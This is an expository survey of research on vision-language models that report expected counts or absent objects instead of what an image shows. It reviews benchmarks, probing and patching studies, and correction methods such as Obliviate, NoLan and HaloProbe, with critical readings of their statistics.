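In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built such a test from 1,392 images. For the animals, OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known kinds, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. The researchers checked the pictures and kept 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. Gemini and GPT-4o also altered the logos of three car brands and two shoe brands, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. The image generators made a similar mistake to the one being tested. When asked for an Audi with five rings, Gemini often drew the usual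 four.

The researchers made the other pictures with code. They changed 20 national flags by adding or removing a star or stripe, and removed or replaced one piece in the starting positions of chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess). They changed boards for chess, xiangqi, Sudoku and Go by adding or removing a row or column. They also altered optical illusions so that the well-known answer became wrong, and drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

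The main test covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered images. On the test images, their mean accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched what common knowledge or the surrounding pattern would suggest. Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5.

| Task | Mean of the five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals' legs | 2.1 | 4.8 |
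| Logos | 6.1 | 15.0 |
| Flags | 9.3 | 25.8 |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 26.3 | 84.7 |
| Rows and columns of boards | 2.3 | 18.2 |
| Optical illusions | 50.9 | 48.5 |
| Patterned grids | 22.4 | 18.2 |
| Mean of the tasks | 17.1 | 30.7 |

The overall mean somewhat overstates the models' accuracy, because the illusion task uses yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets 50%, and half of its pictures are unaltered. Without that task, the five models average 11.4%. On yes-or-no questions about the altered subjects, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", they average only 25.11%.

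Removing the backgrounds raised mean accuracy by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and lowered the share of expected answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues conclude that backgrounds push models towards the expected answer. The drop in expected answers fits that conclusion, but accuracy rose only about half as much as expected answers fell, so many answers changed from the expected number to another wrong number. Removing the backgrounds may also make the parts easier to see, which would help even a model with no bias towards the expected number.

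For Grok 4, o3 and o4-mini, accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to about 40% as the reasoning written before the answer got longer, then fell. The share of expected answers fell throughout. Vo and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to "overthinking", but they didn't set the length of the reasoning, so the models may have written the most reasoning for the hardest questions. On 36.1% of questions, o3 did no reasoning. A version of o4-mini that could crop and enlarge the pictures did so for only 29.66% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by just 1.9 points.

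### Larger changes and newer models

Most of these alterations are small, and some of the correct counts are large. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses mostly small counts and often changes them by more than one. Its 554 pairs of pictures cover 379 subjects, such as a giraffe with five heads and a unicorn with four horns. An image generator made a normal picture of each subject and then an altered copy with the same background, lighting and viewpoint. The researchers checked every pair by hand. The main test offered four options: the true count, the usual count and two others.

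The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human scores come from the majority answers of 25 workers who had passed a counting test, so a typical person would probably do slightly worse. Still, the pictures clearly weren't hard for people to count.

The newest commercial models tested were Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, from June and July 2026. Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Two open models, Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1%), did better on the altered pictures, and GPT-5.6 Luna also scored below the best open models. Alzahrani and colleagues ran these tests with extended reasoning off. Turning it on in four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points, so Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna might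 also score somewhat higher with it.

When a part was missing, as with a three-legged animal that should have four legs, models gave the usual number 64–67% of the time, compared with 22–36% when there were extra parts, depending on how many. Accuracy was also low when the correct count was zero or one, mostly because those pictures had parts removed. The missing-part errors resemble the giraffe problem, since the model reports something absent because it is normally there. Unlike in the earlier zero-count tests, the rest of the animal is in the picture and suggests the missing part.

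When Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some pictures had been edited and asked them to count only what was visible, mean accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised it by the same amount. Blurring removes information, so the gain suggests that recognizing the subject was causing some of the errors. Blurring can't remove the effect completely, because a sharp picture of a few legs or feathers may still show what the animal is.

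The two studies found different effects of model size. Vo and colleagues found that the larger version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the expected answer 68% of the time and the smaller one 53%. In CounterCount, larger models in the same family were usually more accurate on altered pictures and gave the expected answer less often, although Gemma 3 showed the opposite pattern.

### Do the models simply count badly?

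Another explanation is that vision-language models count poorly whether or not there is an expected number. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on plain white pictures containing triangles, squares or circles, alone or together. Each kind of shape shown appeared 1 to 20 times, so there was no particular number to expect. The best model, Qwen2.5 72B, counted correctly 60% of the time with one kind of shape, 56% with two and 45% with three. The 60% result hardly supports the paper's claim that models count reliably when there is only one kind of shape.

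These errors were usually small. With one kind of shape, 40% of Qwen2.5 72B's answers were wrong, and its average error across all answers was 4% of the true count. The wrong answers were therefore off by about 10% on average, such as answering 11 instead of 10.

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, found larger errors in Qwen3-VL-32B. They asked it to count black stones scattered among white ones on a small board. The model did well up to about five stones, but its accuracy was close to zero by 15. Its wrong answers were spread widely above and below the true count.

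A model that counts badly should scatter its answers around the true number, whereas a model with a strong prior should err towards the number it expects. For the altered animals, 94.14% of wrong answers were the normal number of legs. That alone doesn't rule out bad counting, because the normal number was always one below the true number, so an undercount by one would give the same answer. But models that merely miscounted should also have answered "six" fairly often for five-legged mammals, and the tested models made no such errors on normal animals.

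CounterCount gives better evidence because many of its alterations are larger. On altered pictures, models gave the usual count in 39.1% of all answers and made other errors in 11.4%, so 77% of the errors were the usual count. If models had chosen among the three wrong options at random, the share would have been a third. When the models had to supply a number themselves, it was still about 74%.

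A rough calculation can separate the two causes. Suppose a model recalls the usual number for a share $r$ of the pictures and counts in the rest, where it is right with probability $k$. Its accuracy is then

$$\text{normal: } r+(1-r)k,\qquad \text{altered: } (1-r)k.$$

The difference between the two is $r$, so the CounterCount averages give $r=0.916-0.495=0.421$ and $k\approx0.85$. On this account, models recalled the number for about four pictures in ten and counted correctly in about 85% of the others. They should then give the usual number for at least 42% of the altered pictures, and the actual figure of 39.1% is close. Models may instead weigh the picture and the expectation together. The averages also hide large differences between subjects. Models gave the usual number for 73% of the altered pictures of insects and other crawling creatures, but for only 9% of those of houses and other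 buildings.

Other results also suggest that both causes matter. GPT-5 was right in 84.7% of the chess and xiangqi tests but only 4.8% of those on animals' legs, so a general inability to count can't explain its trouble with legs. Moondream-2B, a much smaller model trained to count, was right in 74.4% of the leg tests, so the legs weren't too hard to see. But LLaVA-OneVision, another small model, was poor at counting even without an animal in the picture. It could tell four plain rectangles from five only 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In CounterCount, accuracy on altered pictures also fell from 69% when the right count was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

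The clearest evidence of weak counting comes from trying to stop a model from expecting the usual number. Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini an animal with four legs and one with five, labelled both, and warned it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The model gave the normal number in 13% of its answers, down from 97%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. Most of its answers were neither the normal number nor the true one. GPT-4.1 did much better with the same help, reaching 60.8% accuracy, although it could have copied the "five" from the labelled example.

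### Where does the expected number come from?

A model could answer "four" for a five-legged dog because it learned from text and pictures that dogs have four legs, or because it learned from question-answering datasets that the recorded answer to such questions is usually "four". Testing it on a five-legged dog can't show which, since both lead to the same answer. The difference matters for Shane's claim because there is no general fact about how many giraffes a photograph contains. A model that expects two giraffes must have learned to from the pictures, captions and questions in its training data.

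Unusual numbers better distinguish general knowledge from a habit of giving common answers. A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and people rarely answer "19" to questions about photographs. The most common number in the first VQA dataset was "2". Vo and colleagues report that models often gave the standard number for altered boards, which suggests that they relied on general knowledge about the game.

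When Alzahrani and colleagues changed "parrot" to "animal" in the question, and made similar changes for the other subjects, accuracy and the share of usual answers hardly changed. If a model relied only on how often each answer appeared with the words of a question, asking about an "animal's" legs should have moved its answers for parrots away from "two". The models evidently recognized the parrot in the picture and gave the number that goes with parrots. This is evidence against a prior tied only to the question's wording, but a model could still have learned the number from questions paired with pictures of parrots.

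Experiments that change the recorded answers can separate the effect of question data from that of general knowledge. Dancette and colleagues changed each object's usual answer while the facts about real tables and dogs stayed the same, and RCN, an older counting model, was right only 2% of the time. Training frequencies can therefore override an image without general knowledge, at least in a model of that kind.

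In a related case, Pang and colleagues trained a tiny model from scratch. It learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training pictures showed at most 49 stones. It counted perfectly up to 49 stones and was wrong every time between 50 and 99. Its errors clustered on 49, 5 and 6 rather than around the true count, and in other cases it gave no number. The model had no general knowledge about stones on boards, so the expected numbers must have come from its training examples. The clustering on 49 makes sense because that was the largest number it had learned to give for a picture. But frequency doesn't explain 5 and 6 unless pictures with five or six stones were especially common in training.

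An expected number can also come from the image itself. In Vo and colleagues' patterned grids, the number of circles or lines in a cell increases towards the middle, except in one cell. The researchers invented the grids, so models could not have learned the expected number from a well-known fact or a question dataset. Even so, 43.45% of the answers about the odd cell matched the surrounding pattern.

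Nobody has yet separated the effects of general knowledge and answer frequencies in this way for current models. One could train two copies of the same model on questions that differed only in the usual count for one object, then show both copies the same altered pictures. Vo et al. and Alzahrani et al. tested models that were already trained, so their results show that expected numbers can override images but not how much question datasets contribute to this effect.

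### When the question supplies the expectation

The wording of a question can create an expectation even when the picture gives little reason for one. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) measured this by first asking whether an absent object was there, and then asking a question that assumed it was. For example, for a photograph of a baseball game with no baseball cap in it, the second question was "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?"

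They used two sets of 3,000 COCO photographs. For each one, a program ranked possible objects by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two objects appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The program added up each object's scores with everything in the picture and chose the absent object with the highest total. Because the formula divides by how common each object is, it ranks an object closely associated with those in the picture, such as a baseball cap, above one that appears in all kinds of pictures, such as a person. Each photograph also came with questions about an object that was present and a randomly chosen one that was absent.

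The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the set whose candidate objects came from COCO's labels. In the last column, an answer is correct if it rejects the false premise.

| Model | Object present | Random absent object | Expected absent object | Expected absent object, taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
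| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

All five models were less accurate when the absent object suited the scene, as in POPE, and less accurate still when the question assumed it was there. Programs rather than people checked that the objects were absent, so some may have been in the pictures. Such errors can't easily explain the gap between the last two columns, because both questions were about the same object. But a yes-or-no question offers "no" as an answer, while a question about a logo requires the model to correct the user. Part of the gap may therefore come from a habit of answering whatever the user asks.

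A model can resist one kind of expectation and not another. Molmo-7B-D, which was trained to count, was right about 46% of Vo and colleagues' altered animals, far more than GPT-5 was. Yet Khayatan and colleagues found that it rejected only 29% of the false premises in their questions. Those questions were about logos, colours and other details, so they don't show how often "How many giraffes are there?" would mislead the model when there are none.

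## Where in the model does the prior act, and can it be corrected there?

When a model describes the logo on a baseball cap that isn't in the picture, the information that there is no cap may be missing from everything the model has computed about the picture, or it may be there but have too little effect on the answer. If it is missing, developers need a better image encoder or better training pictures, but if it is there, they may be able to correct the finished model with little work.

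The image encoder turns each small area of the picture into a list of numbers. The language decoder, usually a large language model, passes these lists and the words of the question through a few dozen layers. The output layer uses the decoder's list for the last position in the text to score every possible next word, and these scores determine each word's probability.

### Covered objects and linear probes

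In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), several of whom had helped build POPE, covered one object with a black patch in each of 500 photographs. The photographs came from COCO's training set, which many developers use to train vision-language models. They then asked models whether the object was in the original picture and in the covered one. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "yes" for 95% of the originals, but it also answered "yes" for 51% of the covered pictures. Larger models weren't reliably better. In the Qwen2-VL family, the smallest version correctly answered "no" for 94% of the covered pictures, the middle one for 78% and the largest for 64%.

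Covering an object with a black patch leaves a hint that something is hidden. A person who saw a keyboard next to a small black rectangle might well guess that there was a mouse underneath, and the larger Qwen2-VL models may just be better at guessing. Shane's test gave the tagger no such hint, because she erased the sheep and left only hillside.

To find out where the information about absence goes, Li and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier trained on the numbers inside a model. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and answers "dog" or "no dog" depending on the total. They trained the probes on ordinary pictures and tested them on covered ones. Probes on the image encoder were right almost every time. Probes on the same picture positions in the decoder's last layers were right 94.9% of the time, while the model's own answers were right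 only 80.8% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the decoder has the information but the output layer fails to turn it into the right word.

Li and colleagues also examined the scores that absent objects received while a model wrote a caption. For a picture of a person, a bed and a remote control, "TV" and "laptop" scored higher than absent objects that seldom appear with a remote control. They regard this as a co-occurrence bias in the output layer.

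### What an accurate probe doesn't prove

The comparison between the probes and the output layer is not quite fair, because a probe averages the numbers from many positions, such as all the areas of the picture, while the output layer receives only those from the last position. If the information that a dog is missing stays in the picture's positions, the probe will find it but the output layer can't. The fault would then lie in the decoder, which is supposed to move that information to the last position.

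The scores for "TV" and "laptop" have the same problem. The score for a word $w$ is essentially

$$\ell(w)=u_w\cdot h,$$

where $h$ is the decoder's last list of numbers and $u_w$ is the output layer's set of weights for that word. A high score for "TV" could come from the weights or from a list that already points towards televisions. The score alone can't show which.

The probes' accuracy may also overstate how well they work. If most of the test questions were about the covered objects, the right answer was usually "absent", and a probe biased towards "absent" would have scored well.

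Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the model, which may not use it. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on each attention head, a small unit of the decoder that moves information between positions, to predict whether the model was about to answer correctly or report an absent object. In InternVL3-14B, 589 of the 1,920 probes were more than 75% accurate on new questions. Yet altering the heads' numbers along the directions that the best probes had found lowered the rate of false reports by only half a percentage point. The same procedure lowered it by 11 points in the smaller InternVL3-8B, whose probes were slightly less accurate on average.

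### Unlearning in the output layer

Li and colleagues' remedy, Obliviate, changes only the output layer, which holds about 2% of the model's adjustable numbers. The model first writes new captions for pictures from its own training data. A program compares these with the original captions and picks out each phrase that contains an invented object, such as "the room also contains a TV". Further training then makes those phrases less probable, while ordinary examples keep the model fluent. The quantity to make small is

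$$-\sum\log p(\text{correct text})+\alpha\sum\log p(\text{invented phrases}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the training discourages the invented phrases. For LLaVA-1.5, Li and colleagues used 12,000 captions with invented objects and 36,000 other examples.

Afterwards, LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected 84% of the covered objects, up from 49%. Li and colleagues also tried the same kind of unlearning on all the layers of another model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, and its overall score on the covered pictures fell from 81.9 to 80.4. When they changed only the output layer, the score rose to 83.4. The output layer is therefore a convenient place to correct the error, but the error may not start there, since a change in the output layer could offset a fault from anywhere earlier in the model.

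### Does the image encoder detect that an object is absent?

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, tested LLaVA-1.5's image encoder, which comes from CLIP, by itself. They took the questions from POPE's random setting that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and used CLIP to score how well each picture matched "A photo of a [object]". These scores gave the right answer to 83% of the questions. Ren and colleagues conclude that the encoder can detect whether objects are present and that hallucinations come mainly from the language decoder.

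Their other figures lead to a different conclusion. CLIP detected 98.3% of the objects that were present, and 83.7% of its "present" answers were correct. These figures imply that about 82% of the questions were about objects in the picture. Most of the errors that Ren and colleagues call hallucinations were therefore missed objects. A program that always answered "present" would have scored 82%, almost the same as CLIP. CLIP correctly classified only about 15% of the absent objects.

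The experiment gives fairly good evidence that the encoder detected many of the objects LLaVA-1.5 missed, but it suggests that for absent objects the encoder usually made the same mistake as the full model. That isn't surprising, because a picture of a desk may match "a photo of a mouse" quite well even with no mouse on it. Li and colleagues' probes, trained separately for each kind of object, are probably a better test of what the encoder's numbers contain.

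Ren and colleagues have better evidence that the decoder's expectations affect the answer. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B each question with and without the picture, and measured how far apart the two sets of probabilities were using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. The divergence averaged 1.20 when the model was right and 0.46 when it was wrong. In one example, the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B answered "seven" both with and without a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs.

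The smaller divergence doesn't show whether the prior was too strong or the visual evidence too weak, because a poor encoder would also leave the answer close to the prior.

### Subtracting the answer given without the picture

If a model would answer "seven" without the picture, one remedy is to reduce the score of each word according to how high it scores without the picture. Leng and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2024, called visual contrastive decoding (VCD). It compares the scores for the real picture with those for a distorted copy. NoLan uses the same formula but leaves the picture out altogether. If $\ell$ is a word's score and the reference is either the distorted copy or no picture, the new score is

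$$\ell_{\text{new}}(w)=\ell(w\mid\text{picture})+\alpha\,\big[\ell(w\mid\text{picture})-\ell(w\mid\text{reference})\big].$$

Suppose someone asks how many giraffes are in a picture of a car park, and the only candidate words are "two" and "none". With these invented scores and $\alpha=1$, the method reverses the answer.

| | Score for "two" | Score for "none" | Probability of "two" |
|---|---|---|---|
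| With the picture | 2.0 | 1.6 | 60% |
| Without the picture | 3.0 | 1.0 | 88% |
| After subtraction | 1.0 | 2.2 | 23% |

The new score for "two" is 2.0 + (2.0 − 3.0) = 1.0, and the new score for "none" is 1.6 + (1.6 − 1.0) = 2.2. The picture had already lowered the score for "two" and raised the score for "none", but not enough to put "none" ahead. The subtraction increases both changes, and "none" now scores higher.

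People often describe this as removing the prior, but that isn't quite what it does. In terms of probabilities, with $\alpha=1$,

$$p_{\text{new}}(w)\propto\frac{p(w\mid\text{picture})^2}{p(w\mid\text{reference})}.$$

If the model combines its prior with the evidence by Bayes' rule, the probability it assigns to an answer given the picture is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of the picture. The method squares this probability and divides by the prior, which leaves the prior times the likelihood squared. It therefore keeps the prior and counts the visual evidence twice. Correcting for a change in base rates instead replaces the old prior and leaves the evidence unchanged.

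This difference matters for setting errors, in which the misleading evidence comes from the picture. Suppose a model is asked whether there are sheep. Without a picture, it gives "yes" a probability of 50%, and a picture of an empty green hillside raises that to 80%. The odds go from 1:1 to 4:1. NoLan's subtraction would count the picture's evidence twice, which raises the odds to 16:1, or 94%, and makes the model more confident in sheep that aren't there. Subtracting the model's output for a distorted copy of the picture might work better if the copy still looked green enough to suggest sheep, because that would remove part of the hillside's effect.

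A version called NoLan-Plus changes $\alpha$ from word to word. It subtracts more when the answers with and without the picture are similar, because errors are more likely then. But putting the average divergences into its formula gives similar values of $\alpha$, about 1.6 for wrong answers and 1.4 for right ones.

On POPE's COCO questions, NoLan-Plus raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.0% in the random setting and from 79.0% to 83.6% in the adversarial one. But the unmodified model in this comparison picked its answers at random according to their probabilities, which produces more errors than always choosing the most likely answer. Contrastive methods make probabilities more extreme, which reduces this kind of error even if they don't correct the prior. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) report in *HaloProbe* that unmodified LLaVA-1.5 reached 86.8% on POPE's COCO questions,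 about the same as NoLan-Plus in its easiest setting. The two tests may differ in other ways, but some of NoLan's gain probably came from making the answers less random.

### Turning down parts of the decoder

Probes show what information a model contains, whereas activation patching tests which parts of the model affect its answer. Liu and colleagues ran each question in three ways. In the clean run, the model received the picture as usual. In the corrupted run, they added so much noise to the numbers representing the picture that the model's accuracy fell to chance. In the patched run, they kept the noise but gave one component of the decoder the output it had produced in the clean run. The effect of that component is

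$$\text{effect}=\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupted}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. If restoring a component raises $\Delta$ from 0 to 0.8, that component pushes the model towards the right answer.

Liu and colleagues did this for five models, with 1,000 questions each from POPE's adversarial setting, and compared cases where a model correctly answered "no" with cases where it wrongly answered "yes". Between 26 and 48 components per model had clearly different effects in the two cases. They sorted these into a "visual grounding pathway", whose components favoured the right answer more when the model was correct, and a "hallucination pathway", whose components showed the opposite difference.

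The label "hallucination pathway" is questionable. When the models were wrong, restoring a component of this pathway pushed them slightly towards the *right* answer on average in four of the five models, though in one of those the effect was almost zero. Also, every correct answer in the comparison was "no" and every error was "yes", so a component that simply makes "yes" more likely could end up in the pathway. Adding cases where the model correctly answered "yes" would help to separate such components from those specific to hallucination.

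Liu and colleagues then reduced the output of the hallucination pathway, usually to a half or a quarter of its normal size. On 400 new questions, false reports fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. The largest reduction was in Llama-3.2-Vision, which went from reporting 18.4% of absent objects to reporting 4.4%. In LLaVA-v1.6, reducing all 30 components of the pathway lowered accuracy by nine points, so they reduced only the ten with the largest differences. Reducing randomly chosen components didn't help in any of the three models where they tried it.

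### Do the studies agree on where the error starts?

Li et al., Ren et al. and Liu et al. all blame the language side of the model more than the image encoder. The probes in Li et al. are the best evidence for this. The encoder test in Ren et al. doesn't support it for absent objects, and Liu et al. patched only the decoder, so they couldn't have found a fault in the encoder.

Within the language side, Li and colleagues place the source of the error in the output layer, while Liu and colleagues find that earlier components already push the model towards the wrong answer. When a model was about to report an absent object, restoring its grounding components usually moved the answer towards "yes". Liu and colleagues infer that these components had come to carry an answer that didn't depend on the picture, and that the visual evidence wasn't missing or weak.

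That inference goes too far. The clean run had produced the wrong answer, so restoring any component that contributed to it should move the model back towards the same mistake, whether the decoder had overridden good visual evidence or the encoder had failed to represent the absence. Liu and colleagues also measured every effect by the output layer's scores, so they can't rule out that the error arises when the output layer converts the earlier components' results into scores.

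The remedies don't settle the question either, because a remedy can make "yes" less likely without acting where the error began. Obliviate changes only the output layer, Liu and colleagues' method changes other parts of the model but not the output layer, and contrastive decoding changes no part of the model. All three reduce false reports in at least some models.

### Checking the words of a caption

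HaloProbe leaves the model unchanged and estimates whether each object in a caption is actually in the picture. Earlier detectors relied on attention, the weights that set how much each area of the picture contributes to the next word. Researchers had reported that attention to the picture is lower when the model names an invented object than when it names a real one. Zohrabi and colleagues checked this on LLaVA-1.5's captions for 5,000 COCO photographs. The difference held on average, but at most points in a caption, attention was as high for invented objects as for real ones, or higher.

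Both findings are correct. Attention to the picture falls as a caption goes on, and invented objects tend to appear late. They therefore get less attention on average than real objects, even if they get slightly more than the real objects mentioned near them. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Repetition has a similar effect, because captions repeat real objects more often than invented ones.

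HaloProbe therefore makes two estimates. One is a prior probability $g$ that the object is real, based only on how late the word comes and how often the caption has mentioned it. The other, $f$, comes from a small network that also uses attention and the model's confidence. Zohrabi and colleagues trained that network on data in which real and invented objects were equally common at each position, so that it couldn't simply learn that late words are suspicious. Bayes' rule combines the two:

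$$p(\text{real})=\frac{fg}{fg+(1-f)(1-g)}.$$

Suppose the network assigns an object a somewhat doubtful score of $f=0.3$. If the word comes early in the caption and $g$ is 0.95, the probability that the object is real is 89%. If it comes late and $g$ is 0.6, the probability is only 39%. This prior depends on the position of words in captions, not on how common giraffes are in the training data.

The detector correctly classifies about 90% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentions as real or invented. Most of them are real, so calling every one real would be correct about 84% of the time. The published figures imply that the detector catches roughly 60% of the invented objects, and that about a quarter of the objects it flags as invented are real.

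Zohrabi and colleagues used the detector in two ways. In one, GPT-5 deletes the flagged objects from a finished caption. In the other, the model repeatedly writes five continuations, each about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the program keeps the one with the best balance of real and invented objects. LLaVA-1.5's original caption for a photograph of a giraffe at a zoo added a truck and a bench. The caption chosen with HaloProbe mentions only trees, grass and a fence.

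The deletion method also worked on newer models. The share of Qwen3-VL's captions with an invented object fell from 24.8% to 12.2%, and InternVL3.5's fell from 31.6% to 16.6%. HaloProbe needs the attention weights and a set of labelled captions from each model, so outsiders can't use it on a model whose developer keeps those weights private.

### Real objects that the corrected models miss

A model that always answers "no" makes no false reports but misses every real object, so the table gives both errors as percentages before and after each correction. Most of the figures are calculated from the published results, and those for the reduced components assume that half of the questions were about objects in the picture. Because the tests differ, the table can't be used to rank the corrections.

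| Correction and test | Model | Absent objects reported | Present objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviate, covered objects | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0 → 15.8 | 4.6 → 18.0 |
| Obliviate, covered objects | Qwen2-VL-72B | 35.8 → 9.6 | 5.4 → 15.0 |
| NoLan-Plus, POPE adversarial | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.8 → 9.1 | 27.3 → 23.7 |
| NoLan-Plus, POPE adversarial | InstructBLIP-7B | 27.3 → 9.5 | 21.0 → 25.7 |
| Reduced components, POPE adversarial | Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4 → 4.0 | 15.2 → 21.6 |
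| Reduced components, POPE adversarial | LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 5.0 → 3.0 | 18.0 → 20.0 |
| Reduced components, POPE adversarial | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4 → 4.4 | 12.0 → 26.4 |
| Reduced components, POPE adversarial | InternVL3-8B | 15.6 → 5.6 | 7.6 → 21.6 |
| Reduced components, POPE adversarial | InternVL3-14B | 15.5 → 9.0 | 8.5 → 15.4 |
| HaloProbe, POPE with COCO pictures | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5.0 → 6.6 | 21.3 → 11.9 |

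Reducing components didn't lower the total number of errors in any of the five models. In Llama-3.2-Vision, false reports fell by 14 points and misses rose by slightly more. Liu and colleagues report only a small loss of accuracy because these changes nearly cancel out. A developer could probably get much of the same effect by requiring a higher probability before the model answers "yes". Liu and colleagues intended the experiment as a test of cause and effect and say it isn't a method ready for use.

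Obliviate did better. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, it gained 176 correct rejections among the 500 covered pictures and lost 67 correct answers among the 500 originals. NoLan-Plus reduced both kinds of error in LLaVA-1.5, but one would expect the same result if the model's answers had simply become less random.

HaloProbe shows the opposite pattern on POPE. Its correction raised accuracy from 86.8% to 90.7% because the model missed far fewer real objects, though it reported absent objects slightly more often. This is further evidence that models contain visual information their answers don't use, but here the information was mostly about objects that were present.

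### Captions and other tests

Deleting doubtful objects makes captions shorter, sometimes much shorter. In one of Zohrabi and colleagues' examples, a caption about three laptops on a kitchen counter goes from 108 words to 44 and no longer mentions keyboards, a mouse or a bowl. They chose the example to illustrate the method and give no average length for the edited captions. Judging by their other figures, little is lost overall. Qwen3-VL's F1 score, which combines the share of mentioned objects that are real with the share of real objects that are mentioned, stayed at 74.6. Since the captions had fewer invented objects, they must also have mentioned slightly fewer real ones.

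Other corrections can make captions longer and more repetitive. When Zohrabi and colleagues tried an existing method that alters LLaVA-1.5's attention to the picture, the average caption grew from 91 tokens to 96, with less varied wording. The longest repeated stretch grew from about three tokens to seven, and one caption kept repeating "rice pilaf with rice". CHAIR wouldn't penalize this repetition, because it only measures whether the objects mentioned are in the picture.

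Gains on one test often shrink or disappear on another. When Li and colleagues applied VCD to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model's F1 score on POPE rose from 77.6 to 81.3. But the share of covered objects it rejected barely changed, from 49.0% to 49.2%, and the share of its captions with invented objects rose slightly, from 46.7% to 47.4%. Their own method, Obliviate, has the same weakness in newer models. It raised the share of covered objects that Qwen2-VL-72B rejected from 64% to 90%, but the share of captions with invented objects fell only from 15.4% to 15.2%.

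Liu and colleagues tested their reduced components on AMBER, another set of questions about images, without adjusting them again. On questions about whether an object was present, false reports fell by 10–42% in four models and hardly changed in the fifth. On questions about relations between objects, they fell by more than a third in three models. On questions about attributes such as colour, only two models improved much. The correct answer to every AMBER question they used was "no", so these results can't show whether the models also rejected more true statements.

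HaloProbe depends on captions having the usual structure. When Zohrabi and colleagues tested it on invented objects that appeared unusually early in the caption and real ones that appeared unusually late, its accuracy fell to 62%. A detector trained without the separate prior scored 53%, hardly better than guessing.

Counting doesn't always improve when object detection does. MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, scores object existence and counting separately, each out of 200. With NoLan-Plus, LLaVA-1.5's existence score rose from 176 to 190 and its counting score from 125 to 152. InstructBLIP's existence score rose more, from 141 to 180, but its counting score fell from 75 to 65.

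## Does more data help, or must data be collected differently?

Corrections to a finished model can only use what it learned in training. Developers can also change the training data, either by adding more of the usual kind or by collecting data that record absences and counts. One argument for adding more of the usual kind is that even rare kinds of caption become numerous in a large collection. LAION-2B, for example, contains about two million examples of negation.

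### Larger models and datasets

Kamath and colleagues tested the effect of scale on 32 versions of OpenCLIP, which differed in model size, training length and the size of the training set (80 million, 400 million or two billion image-text pairs). For each picture, a model had to pick the best-fitting caption. The counting captions had the form "3 light bulbs", with every number from 2 to 10 as an option. The four negation captions each described an object as lacking some property, and only one was true. For a shiny red ball, the three false captions might describe it as not shiny, not red or not round, while the true one describes it as not square.

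With more computing power, counting improved slowly, negation barely improved and spatial reasoning didn't improve at all. Kamath and colleagues estimate that matching people on negation would take an impractical amount of computing. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of some of the models they tested. People got 100% on all three tests.

| Model | Spatial | Counting | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
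| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 (small) | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, translated captions added | 27.4 | 23.3 | 15.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (large) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 |
| o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 |

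OpenCLIP's negation scores are far below chance. The models ignore the word "not" and pick the caption whose attribute best fits the object, which is nearly always the wrong one. Better attribute recognition therefore lowers their scores. The trend is nearly flat, but the models may still have improved somewhat at negation, with better recognition offsetting the gain.

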